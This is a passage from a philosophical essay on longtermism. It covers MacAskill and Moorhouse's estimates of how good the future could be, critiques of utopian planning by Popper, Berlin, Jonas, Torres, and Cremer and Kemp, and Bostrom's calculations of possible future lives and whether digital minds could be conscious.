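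They accept that the joint method is easygoing, but object that it isn't very plausible. If a universe contained millions of galaxies of suffering that exactly cancelled millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could, on the joint method, raise the whole from the value of extinction to that of a mostly-great future. Theories that limit the difference humanity makes can prefer one option to another that is at least as likely to bring the universe up to every level of value, and more likely for some levels. And if there is no limit on how bad things can get, the joint method may favour human extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a superb one.

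I think this is a fairly good argument that easygoing views are rarer than they look, but a weaker one that they are false. Every theory on the list, including the linear ones, has some consequence that most people would reject. Someone could reasonably find the odd behaviour of the joint method easier to accept than the claim that a wonderful solar system is worth almost nothing relative to what was possible. The argument also doesn't cover theories on which some futures can't be compared.

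### The choice of baseline

All these fractions depend on the benchmark, which may seem arbitrary. Why should anyone judge a happy civilisation against an outcome so good that there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one?

Moorhouse and MacAskill try to keep their benchmark fixed by defining the 99.99th percentile with the probabilities that a much better-informed observer would give, and then holding that future constant. An improvement that made every outcome better would therefore count as progress instead of just raising the benchmark. The two points that set the scale, extinction and a best feasible future, are still chosen for convenience. Within a single theory this is harmless, because moving them changes the numbers without changing which options are better.

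It stops being harmless for someone who is undecided between theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal credence to a linear theory and two bounded ones. The linear theory gives common-sense utopia 0.0001 of the value of a best feasible future, and each bounded theory gives it 0.8. Averaging these, she gets

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53.

So by the simplest method of averaging, common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future after all.

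Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every theory. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the simple method, that discovery should have led people to give the linear theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of familiar size, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods treat the gap as larger on the linear theory, which gives that theory more influence and makes the combined view fussy. But they call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't insist on the conclusion. They also mention a reply, that on a linear theory the most important possible worlds are those with even more to gain than this one, so the theory should have little influence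 here. For someone undecided between the theories, then, the difficulty of reaching a mostly-great future depends on how to compare them, which is an unsolved problem.

The low fractions can be misread. They measure how much better the future could have been, and a future with a low fraction could still be wonderful. In April 2026, while answering readers in an online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a "missing mood" in the series. He wrote that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value sounds barren, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could dwarf everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

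### Whether people would converge on the good

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote for their employer, the research organisation Forethought, considers whether humanity might aim at the best future in the same way.

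The hopeful view is that the best future has a wide basin of attraction, meaning that societies with many different starting points would end up there. This would justify Bostrom's idea that good civilisations approach the best they can be. To reach that future, most people with power would have to find the correct moral view and want to act on it. They would have to care about whatever is best, even if it differed from what they now support. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed that even a global dictator would probably get there under good conditions.

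Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this reveals little about what people want in the end, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Small differences in people's aims could also grow, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People have also been under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

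Moral progress gives some further hope, as slavery and the subjugation of women have lost most of their defenders. But people who grew up with modern values will tend to think history has been moving in the right direction. Even if the progress is real, much of it came about because the victims protested and organised. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't do that, and someone could design digital minds that never complain. The victims of some of the largest mistakes in common-sense utopia would therefore be unable to point them out.

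Future people may have help from superintelligent AI, which would reason far better than any human. It could correct the factual errors and contradictions that cause many moral disagreements, and show people what they would believe after a million years of thought. Forethought expects this to help, but doubts that people would follow the advice. Someone may buy her partner a birthday present even if she suspects that, after long reflection, she would decide the money should go to strangers.

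Wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself loses little by giving the rest away. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival. Patient people who save for the distant future may gradually come to own more of the world, but patience doesn't make their aims good, and the important decisions may come before their share has grown much.

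Forethought's main argument against convergence is that it may fail whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different moral views may not come to agree. Even two committed hedonists would need to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently, and a near-best future may require agreement on dozens of such details.

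This argument seems stronger to me if there are no moral facts. If there are, people can come to accept a conclusion that first sounded alien, as they did with the abolition of slavery over a few generations. But early decisions could fix the outcome before that happens, a possibility known as lock-in.

Forethought thinks self-interest would make the future better even if nobody aimed at the good, much as shoppers and shopkeepers have made the world much richer while mostly looking after themselves. But it thinks this probably wouldn't be enough. People have selfish reasons to improve their own lives, but usually none to create vast numbers of additional happy lives. Self-interest may also not lead people to the very best experiences, which might be possible only for minds so different from ours that no human could become one and remain the same person.

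### Trade and threats

Forethought places more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, that reaches the right view and can bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians would lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy. People with different values can also share resources. A group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

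Advanced technology could make such bargains easier, since AI systems could search for good deals and might make contracts impossible to break. But trade works badly between groups that all want as many resources as possible for different, very specific purposes. Two religions that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If the correct view is linear, meaning that value grows in proportion to resources, what its supporters can achieve would therefore depend mostly on the share of resources they start with. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic aims, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those with linear views.

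Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If one group cares about animals, a group that doesn't can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless the first group gives up some of its resources. The animal lovers lose whether they give in or refuse, and would have been better off if the other group had never existed. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, so carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

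If some groups carry out threats on a small but significant scale, Forethought expects a mostly-great future to be likely only on a bounded theory of value that subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit and doesn't give bads much extra weight. If people can prevent such threats, a mostly-great future is generally likely on bounded theories and unlikely only on linear ones. Preventing threats is therefore valuable on most of the theories, even if it requires some sacrifice. Forethought is not confident that any legal system could do this reliably, and says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Researchers have published little about it, partly because they fear that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely.

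Trade also depends on who has the power to bargain. If a handful of people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. If the majority decides everything by vote, it may ban something it cares little about, even though a minority values it above all else.

After weighing all this, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, given survival, is 5–10% of what it could be. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he had put it below 1%, and the case for convergence and trade first moved him close to 10%. He did not calculate these figures, and an estimate that has already changed several-fold could easily change again. If it did, the factor of 36 between improving the future and securing it would change too.

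### Whether anyone can do much about it

Even if most of the possible value is at stake, people today may have no way of affecting it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position. He thinks more value is at stake in improving the future than in ensuring survival, and that fewer people work on it, but because of this argument he claims only that the two are in the same range of importance. An asteroid defence either works or doesn't, but improving the values of a far-future society requires predicting which influences will last.

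He does suggest trying to prevent a small group from taking power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as obedience, and improving society's future decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Most of this would be worth doing for the sake of people alive now, and Moorhouse wrote in the discussion thread that the very long term rarely determines what he thinks Forethought should work on.

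One of those readers accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but asked why anyone should aim for them. The reader argued that humanity will probably miss, as Forethought itself says, and so might do better to improve society's ability to make things better and settle for a future that is very good, stable and fairly easy to reach. MacAskill partly answers this in his introduction to the series. He thinks that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake, and that the aim for now should be viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. In practice he and the reader would support many of the same reforms. They would disagree only once society was very good and stable, when the reader would be content to keep it that way and MacAskill would still want to leave it open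 to change.

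## The case that aiming at an ideal society is dangerous

MacAskill advises against committing to one vision of the best future because people know too little to choose well. An older argument goes further and holds that people who set out to build an ideal society will do great harm on the way, however kind their intentions, and that the better they expect the result to be, the more harm they will accept. Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin made this argument with Nazism and Soviet communism in mind, long before Bostrom estimated the value of settling galaxies. Critics of Bostrom and Ord have since revived the argument.

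### Popper on blueprints

In *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels, Karl Popper (1947) says he thinks Utopianism leads to violence. By Utopianism he means the view that rational politics requires people to decide what the best kind of state would be before they plan a route to it. This view seems to follow from the idea that an action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to reach some end.

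His reason is that people cannot use science to choose between ends. A planner can no more learn from social science which society is best than a scientist can learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. Argument helps, but nobody can count on it to produce agreement, so people with rival blueprints for society disagree much as followers of different religions do. Anyone who thinks that rational policy requires a single settled goal therefore has to win their rivals over or crush them.

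The time it takes to build a new society makes this worse, because the process changes people, and they may stop wanting what the planners wanted. If the goal changes partway through, the sacrifices already made may have moved society away from the new goal. The planners can prevent this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which means propaganda, the suppression of criticism and finally the destruction of all opposition.

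In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper had added that a planner who rebuilds everything at once cannot learn from the results. If a government changes ten institutions in the same year and the economy collapses, any one of the changes or any combination of them could be to blame. That gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible explanations and only one result to judge them by. Critics could help narrow these down, but a government strong enough to force the plan through will probably have frightened them into silence. Popper instead recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution, watch what happens and correct their mistakes.

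This is good advice when reforms work separately, but some don't. For example, a country that changes which side of the road it drives on has to switch all its drivers at once. A reformer who tests each change alone may also reject several that would have worked together.

Popper was open to enormous projects. He wanted a guaranteed minimum income, hospitals and an end to illiteracy, and he saw no reason why an international court and police force couldn't suppress wars of aggression. But he objected to any plan that requires everyone to keep serving the same distant goal. His rule was to work for "the elimination of concrete evils" and leave happiness to private effort.

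Under Popper's distinction, some efforts to reduce existential risk fight concrete evils, while others seem to pursue abstract goods. In the same lecture, he feared that new weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade, so preventing a nuclear war clearly counts as fighting a concrete evil. Making sure that humanity one day reaches technological maturity looks much more like pursuing an abstract good. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both, but someone who accepts Popper's rule could support the first and refuse to make the second an aim of policy.

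The argument is weakest in its step from disagreement to violence. Popper shows that debate may fail to settle which society is best, but people in many countries hold incompatible ideals and settle their disputes by voting. Violence becomes likely when someone also insists on one goal for everybody and has the power to impose it. A movement that relies on persuasion, and accepts defeat when persuasion fails, needn't hurt anyone, though it may never reach its ideal.

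Popper also thought people could agree about evils more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer can describe what is happening to them. That is often true, but a policy based on complaints would miss the victims in Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples who accept their treatment or, like farmed animals, can't protest.

Popper's most direct challenge to Bostrom is his claim that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a means to the happiness of later ones, no matter how happy those generations would be or how many of them there are. One of his reasons was that the same principle would lead us to sacrifice each later period to the one after it. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who weighs harms against benefits would stop making sacrifices once the later gains no longer exceeded them. His conclusion depends instead on another premise, that nobody should ever balance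 one person's misery against another person's happiness. Total utilitarians reject that premise, so their disagreement with Popper about utopia starts from a disagreement about morality.

### Berlin on goods that conflict

Popper allowed that particular ideals could be realised, but Isaiah Berlin, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), denied that a perfect society was possible even in principle. In a version of the essay published in The New York Review of Books, he recalls learning as a philosophy student at Oxford that Socrates and Plato thought rational methods could establish how to live as surely as they had established facts about the moon. If they were right, a wise enough society could know the answers and live by all of them.

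Berlin replied that some of the greatest goods exclude one another. Strict justice conflicts with mercy, and "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". In another text, reprinted by The Great Ideas (2022), he wrote that knowledge can conflict with happiness, since learning that one has an incurable disease makes nobody happier or freer. He concluded that a whole in which all good things coexist is "conceptually incoherent". Maden (2023) explains in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* that Berlin thought there were many good ways to live and that no single ideal could contain them all, a view distinct from relativism.

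Technology could ease some of these conflicts. When food is plentiful, feeding the hungry takes less from everyone else's liberty. But a judge who shows mercy gives up some strict justice however rich the society is. First Things' *The One and the Many* points out that Berlin once limited his claim to what is incoherent "in terrestrial terms", although he usually wrote as if it held everywhere. The qualification matters because a civilisation that could redesign minds might remove the desire for one of two conflicting goods, though the people who valued that good would be unlikely to see this as reconciling the two.

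Even if Berlin is right about perfection, Moorhouse and MacAskill can keep their benchmarks, because the best feasible future can contain conflicts and losses. Their scale is harder to defend if, as Berlin says, a choice between great goods may bring an "irreparable loss". If no amount of one good can make up for losing another, a single number may not be able to measure how good a future is. But Berlin still thought people had to choose and strike balances, so he can't have believed that all such comparisons were impossible.

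In a passage quoted by The Open University, he also holds the belief in a final solution responsible, "more than any other" belief, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of ideals such as progress and the happiness of future generations. By a final solution he means a state of society that reconciles all human aims. If people expect such a society to make everyone happy for ever, almost any sacrifice will seem justified.

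Berlin borrowed an image from the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. In the passages Maden quotes, Berlin accepts that a desperate situation may justify sacrifices, and even coercion, for a near goal. He condemns mass killing for a distant goal, because the deaths are certain and the ideal is never reached.

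Berlin treated the distance and uncertainty of an ideal as reasons against making sacrifices for it. Expected value calculations also include uncertainty, but in them a large enough benefit can outweigh a tiny probability of achieving it. Someone who accepts this reasoning can admit that the ideal will almost certainly fail and still recommend the sacrifice.

Berlin's two claims don't depend on each other. Belief in a perfect society could be harmless even if such a society is impossible, for example among monks who impose their rule only on themselves. If a perfect society is possible, people might still kill one another over who gets to build it.

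Berlin and Popper also objected to fixed designs. Berlin observed that each generation's solutions create problems its children must solve, so a society fixed in an ideal form would cope badly. Popper similarly criticized Plato's *Republic*, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, describes a system meant to stop all political and social change. This objection doesn't apply to MacAskill's viatopia, which is supposed to leave the destination open, or to Bostrom's preference for a sustainable trajectory over a sustainable state.

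### Jonas's prohibition

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas came to the subject of utopia through technology. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argues that modern technology has given human action a moral significance that traditional ethics never had to deal with. Older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, but people can now damage the whole Earth for generations, often through many small decisions that look harmless. Their power to change the world has also grown faster than their ability to predict the results.

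In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas therefore forbids people to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", according to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English translation in the Claremont Review of Books. He directs this prohibition against the assumption that humanity must keep improving its condition at all costs. He also recommends a "heuristics of fear", in which people make themselves vividly imagine what a new technology could do to their descendants, so that the danger moves them to act.

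Popper and Berlin worried about violence against people who stand in an ideal's way. Jonas's rule would forbid even a project that everyone supports, if it could destroy humanity. The rule also protects humanity's "essence", so Jonas would forbid people to gamble on rebuilding human nature. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that permanently ruling out such rebuilding might itself be an existential catastrophe.

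Taken literally, the rule forbids too much. Almost any large project carries some tiny risk of extinction, and so does doing nothing, since an asteroid could strike a civilisation that had refused to build defences. The rule is much more plausible as a ban on accepting a serious risk to humanity just to make life better. It would then let people take risks to prevent extinction and ignore extremely remote risks. But someone would have to decide how small a risk must be before people may ignore it, and an absolute ban was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

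Jonas also needs to explain why humanity must continue. He models responsibility on a parent's duty to a helpless child, and argues that living things have purposes and so prefer existence to non-existence. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, finds this argument untenable but defends the duty to continue humanity in another way. Tiarsmith argues that anyone who thinks a moral principle is objectively binding must want there to be people who can follow it, and so can't be indifferent to extinction. Tiarsmith also finds a paradox in theories that include duties to future generations but no duty to ensure that there will be any. Under such a theory, people do wrong if they leave their descendants a ruined planet, but they avoid that wrong if they ruin it so thoroughly that no descendants are born.

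If this works, the duty to preserve humanity doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. But it can create the same temptation as utopia, because people who put humanity's survival before everything else may think it justifies almost any measure. Tiarsmith asks in the last chapter whether inhumane means are permissible for the sake of survival. Even Jonas, a critic of utopia, was willing to weigh the advantages of autocracy. He considered whether Marxist regimes might restrain consumption better than capitalist ones, because on paper they had central planning, total power and an ascetic morality, but he judged that in practice they were just as devoted to growth and technology.

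### Torres on astronomical value

The current version of the argument targets longtermism, the view that the most important consequences of what people do now lie in the far future. Émile Torres (2021) claims in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay in the magazine *Current Affairs*, that longtermism contains everything necessary for genocide in the name of future value.

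Torres bases the case on longtermists' own calculations. Like Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill calculated the value of reducing the risk of extinction. Assuming a future of 10¹⁴ lives, they valued a near-term reduction of a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) at a million lives. Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and another that reduces the risk of extinction by this amount. By this calculation, the two are equally good, and a larger estimate of the future population would make the second button better, even if pressing it meant letting billions of people die.

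Torres finds the same attitude in Bostrom's descriptions of past disasters. Bostrom called the worst catastrophes in history "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and he called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a small misstep for mankind". He also called such events tragic for the people they affect, but Torres thinks people who learn to see the World Wars as ripples will find it easier to excuse future atrocities.

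Much of Torres's evidence is about neglect. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn has said that it isn't an existential risk without runaway warming. Beckstead once argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. It is a serious objection that these views could lead people to abandon those most in need, but deciding not to fund a hospital is very different from ordering a massacre.

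To close that gap, Torres needs the further premise that people may actively harm others whenever the calculation favours it. Pure consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results, supplies that premise, but other moral theories can too. Popper recalled people who burned others alive, sincerely intending to save souls from hell, and they weren't utilitarians. The danger requires an enormous promised good, a willingness to sacrifice some people for others, and enough confidence to act. Total utilitarianism greatly reduces the confidence needed, since with 10¹⁴ lives at stake a chance of one in a hundred million is enough to justify acting.

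Torres also objects to the goal itself. In Torres's account, fulfilling humanity's "potential" means subjugating nature, replacing humans with a superior posthuman species and filling the universe with simulated minds. Most people now alive might not want that even if it worked. Cremer and Kemp warn that if only some people can upgrade their bodies, a genetic elite might come to rule everyone else.

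Whether this is fair depends on how the change would happen. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", the posthuman writer is the reader's possible future self, so nobody has been replaced. If people choose for themselves whether to change, those who refuse may lose nothing. But on the total view, a future of 10²⁰ happy posthumans would be far better than the present even if they had pushed aside eight billion unwilling humans. Torres is right that this measure of success doesn't by itself protect the losers.

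The essay ends with the treatment of critics. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists, and that another critic came to fear for his safety. This resembles the suppression of dissent that Popper predicted, and people who believe the whole future is at stake do have a motive to silence critics. But these reports come from one side of a bitter dispute, and academics in many fields put pressure on their opponents without believing in any utopia.

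### Constraints, uncertainty and thought experiments

Longtermists can answer that side constraints limit what anyone may do for the future. These are moral rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, that hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. Ord, for instance, warns in *The Precipice* against using high stakes as a reason to act without integrity.

The answer depends on the kind of constraint. Many people who reject consequentialism still think a constraint may be broken when enough is at stake. Suppose someone would allow the killing of one innocent person only to save at least a million others. On the figures above, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million meets her threshold. She can avoid this conclusion by counting only identifiable people whom the killing would save, or by treating the rule as absolute. An absolute rule is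 safer here, but it applies more clearly to killing than to policies that slightly increase the danger to millions of people, which are the kind governments usually have to decide on.

Moral uncertainty might also restrain people, because someone who isn't sure that total utilitarianism is correct has a reason to avoid acts that are wrong under most other theories. But Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual ways of combining theories tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh the others once the possible future population is large. Uncertainty restrains people more if they treat it as a reason to compromise between theories, or to avoid anything that is monstrous under a plausible theory.

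Defenders can also object that Torres reads thought experiments as policy proposals. Nobody has a button that trades a million lives for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and the usual proposals for reducing that risk, such as monitoring for new diseases, don't involve killing anyone. Philosophers often use absurd cases to find out what a principle implies, and they often don't like what they find.

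This argument defends Greaves and MacAskill's calculation well, but it is a weaker defence of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers technologies that would devastate civilisation by default once discovered. Its suggested protections include a world government or something equally effective, and surveillance through "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and wrote, in a box headed "Policy Implications", that some scenarios would require worldwide surveillance before anyone had invented the technology. The recommendation is conditional on such technologies existing, but a politician who wanted the surveillance anyway could easily leave out that condition.

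### The techno-utopian approach and its response risk

Cremer and Kemp's criticism is broader than Torres's, and they accuse fewer people of bad intentions. They argue that the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the founding paradigm of research on existential risk, is based on three views. The first is transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human. Its supporters expect posthuman lives to be longer and richer than ours. The second is total utilitarianism, which makes it important for as many good lives as possible to exist. The third is strong longtermism, the view that people are sometimes obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-term future. Together, these views imply that humanity must not fail to achieve a vast technological future.

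Cremer and Kemp call this an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to fit. This is a fair way to describe a tradition, but it makes the criticism harder to apply to individuals. Ord leaves the final aim open, while Moorhouse and MacAskill try to cover theories that reject total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp reply that authors who leave value undefined in theory return to the techno-utopian picture in practice. They cite the attention Ord gives to settling space.

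Cremer and Kemp also doubt that many people share these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some of those will be total utilitarians. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp think it is reckless for a small and unusual group to decide which risks everyone else should run, though they don't claim that the group's size or makeup makes its beliefs false.

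Cremer and Kemp most fear response risk, the danger that responding to a hazard will itself cause harm. Climate scientists count this as part of the overall risk. For example, people could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but if a war destroyed the equipment, the planet might warm again disastrously fast. Cremer and Kemp apply the idea to politics. Governments that invoke an emergency often take powers they don't give back, and they could use a threat to the whole species to justify almost anything.

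They give several American examples. Congress adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin today's surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the authority to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build an unprecedented system of official secrecy. Emergency powers may not even save lives. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, after controlling for the severity of the disasters.

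These cases support the claim that fear of catastrophe can do lasting political damage. They don't show that belief in utopia causes it, because the officials involved were afraid of terrorists and Soviet missiles and weren't pursuing a utopia. Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach carries an especially high response risk, but say they won't compare it with alternatives. Without that comparison, the evidence counts against any approach that takes human extinction seriously, including one that cares only about people alive today.

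They do have an argument for a special danger, which is that the approach creates a trap. If dangerous technologies arrive, people may need oppressive surveillance to survive them. If people refuse to develop those technologies, they may never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom's definition also counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks a modest future is perfectly acceptable can simply walk away from the dangerous technology. Someone who holds Bostrom's view has a reason to go on, and so to demand the surveillance. The trap is weaker than it sounds, because only a permanent halt counts as a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. (Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop technological progress, and doubt that humanity can make itself safe before deciding what it is aiming for.)

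Their remedy is democracy, with ordinary citizens deliberating about which risks to take and approving policies before governments adopt them. They think it vanishingly unlikely that such citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation. That seems right, so democratic control would probably be a strong protection against such calculations. Democracies also have a good record of preventing famine. But democratic control would probably be a much weaker protection against policies driven by fear. An elected legislature passed the Patriot Act, and a democracy gave its president sole control of nuclear weapons. Voters may also ignore foreigners and people not yet born.

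### What the historical record can show

Everyone in this tradition appeals to the twentieth century. Cremer and Kemp observe that Marx never intended communism to justify brutal dictatorships, but Stalin used it that way. The example shows that a benevolent ideal doesn't prevent its followers from killing on a huge scale, and may help them justify it. The good intentions of today's longtermists therefore offer little reassurance about what others might do with their ideas.

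Berlin made a stronger claim when he blamed one belief above all others. To test it, a historian would need to compare movements with and without utopian ideals, and count the peaceful ones as well as the murderous ones. If ten utopian movements committed mass murder, that would be much stronger evidence for Berlin's claim if there were twenty such movements in total than if there were two thousand. Robert Owen's followers tried to build an ideal community in Indiana in the 1820s, and it failed within a few years without a massacre. King Leopold's agents in the Congo killed and mutilated enormous numbers of people for rubber and ivory, not to build a perfect society.

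Even the communist case is open to different explanations. An article about Berlin in The New York Review of Books describes as "broad-brush" his account tracing modern tyranny to the Enlightenment's belief in social harmony. In *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, a book-length reply to Popper, the Marxist philosopher Maurice Cornforth (1968) insisted that Marxism was a scientific outlook that tests its ideas and policies. The Soviet state punished people who reported failures, which is hard to reconcile with Cornforth's claim, but also suggests that the lack of any check on the rulers mattered at least as much as their goal. Civil war and one-party rule accompanied the ideology, and a handful of cases can't show how much each contributed.

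Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe from the newer danger using history either, because no government has ever ruled in the name of 10¹⁴ future lives. The resemblance to earlier movements is still a reason to worry and to deny such a movement unchecked power.

### The cost of having no long-term aim

Popper told people to work on the most urgent evil in their own society, and said that their immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. People who followed that rule would give little attention to problems that build up over centuries. A society also can't learn by trial and error which technologies cause extinction, because no one would survive the mistake. Jonas meant his heuristics of fear for such cases. Although both men criticized utopianism, Jonas wanted people to feel the calamities of distant generations as if they were present, while Popper warned them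 not to let the far future distract them from those who suffer now.

Jonas's position shows that a society can plan for the distant future without picturing an ideal one, since it can aim to prevent irreversible harm. This avoids most of what Popper and Berlin feared, as long as the measures it takes are open to criticism and no party controls them all. (Amartya Sen and Gerald Gaus disagree about whether reformers also need a picture of the ideal to guide them, which is a separate matter from whether the picture is dangerous.)

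But preventing harm doesn't settle every question. If Forethought is right that early decisions about space or the rights of digital minds could become permanent, people who refuse to think about the best use of a galaxy will still end up with a rule about who owns it, probably written by whoever gets there first.

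## What physics and engineering allow

Rules about who owns a galaxy matter only if someone can get there. Bostrom's enormous future populations depend on people or their machines being able to settle other stars, and so does Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a happy Earth would achieve only a tiny fraction of possible value. "Able" could mean that no law of physics forbids it, that engineers could eventually do it, or that some society would choose to do it. For example, a road tunnel from London to New York would break no physical law, and engineers might one day manage to dig one, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying for it.

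*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes in technical detail how a civilisation could send machines to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg practise "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They admit that estimating when or whether anyone could build a design is much harder than checking it against physics. So they assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that humans can automate any task they can perform. Experience gives both assumptions some support, though nobody has tried to automate anything on the scale they describe.

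### Counting the possible lives

Bostrom calculates his figure of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the computing power a civilisation could get from each star, and the computing power a human mind needs.

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second

10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

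If each mind lives for a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives a century. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so that is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

Only the number of stars comes from observation, and Bostrom calls it a rough approximation. The figure of 10⁴² operations per second comes from a 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", vast computers powered by a star's light, and it depends on molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. The 10¹⁷ is a typical estimate of the human brain's operations per second, to which Bostrom adds "or less". Researchers can count neurons and connections, but they have to guess how much of that activity a copy would need to reproduce. If a mind needs a thousand times less computation, the number of lives is a thousand times larger. Bostrom also assumes that simulating the minds' surroundings requires little extra computation.

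Computers no more efficient than human brains could perform the assumed 10⁴² operations per second on the Sun's power. That much computing would run 10²⁵ minds. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 38 watts per mind, and a human brain runs on about 20. But this would require capturing nearly all of a star's light and using it for thinking, with nothing left over for bodies or food.

For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also estimates how many biological humans the supercluster could hold. He supposes that ten billion could live around an average star, which gives a total of 10²³. He doesn't derive the ten billion, which is close to the Earth's present population. He also mentions a much higher figure, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković had derived from the rate at which the supercluster's entropy increases. Bostrom prefers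 not to rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

The table uses the same inputs to show how much the number of lives possible over a billion years (ten million centuries) depends on digital minds and on leaving the solar system. It ignores travel time and assumes that each life lasts a century.

| Where humanity lives | Digital minds are conscious | Only biological minds are conscious |
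| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout the Virgo Supercluster | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| In the solar system | 10³² | 10¹⁷ |
| On Earth | 5 × 10²² | 10¹⁶ |

The last row uses Bostrom's figure of a billion people living sustainably on Earth. Its figure for digital minds on Earth assumes they use all the sunlight that reaches the planet, which would leave none for plants.

The number of possible future lives depends more on digital consciousness than on interstellar travel. One star could support a hundred times as many conscious digital lives as a whole supercluster could support biological ones. If neither is possible, the total drops by a factor of at least 10²⁸, but it is still more than a million times the number of people alive now.

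### Whether digital minds could be conscious

A computer might reproduce everything a person says and does and still feel nothing. A supercluster full of such computers would contain no lives of the kind Bostrom's argument depends on.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of digital minds to computationalism, the view that the mind is a computer and that thinking is essentially computation. Grba reports that this view is popular among AI scientists and some philosophers, but that others present strong arguments and evidence that intelligence and consciousness are evolved biological phenomena, which may not carry over to other materials. Bostrom's larger figure depends on computationalism being true of consciousness as well as intelligence. A machine that could solve every problem a human can would support the claim about intelligence,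 but it wouldn't show whether the machine is conscious.

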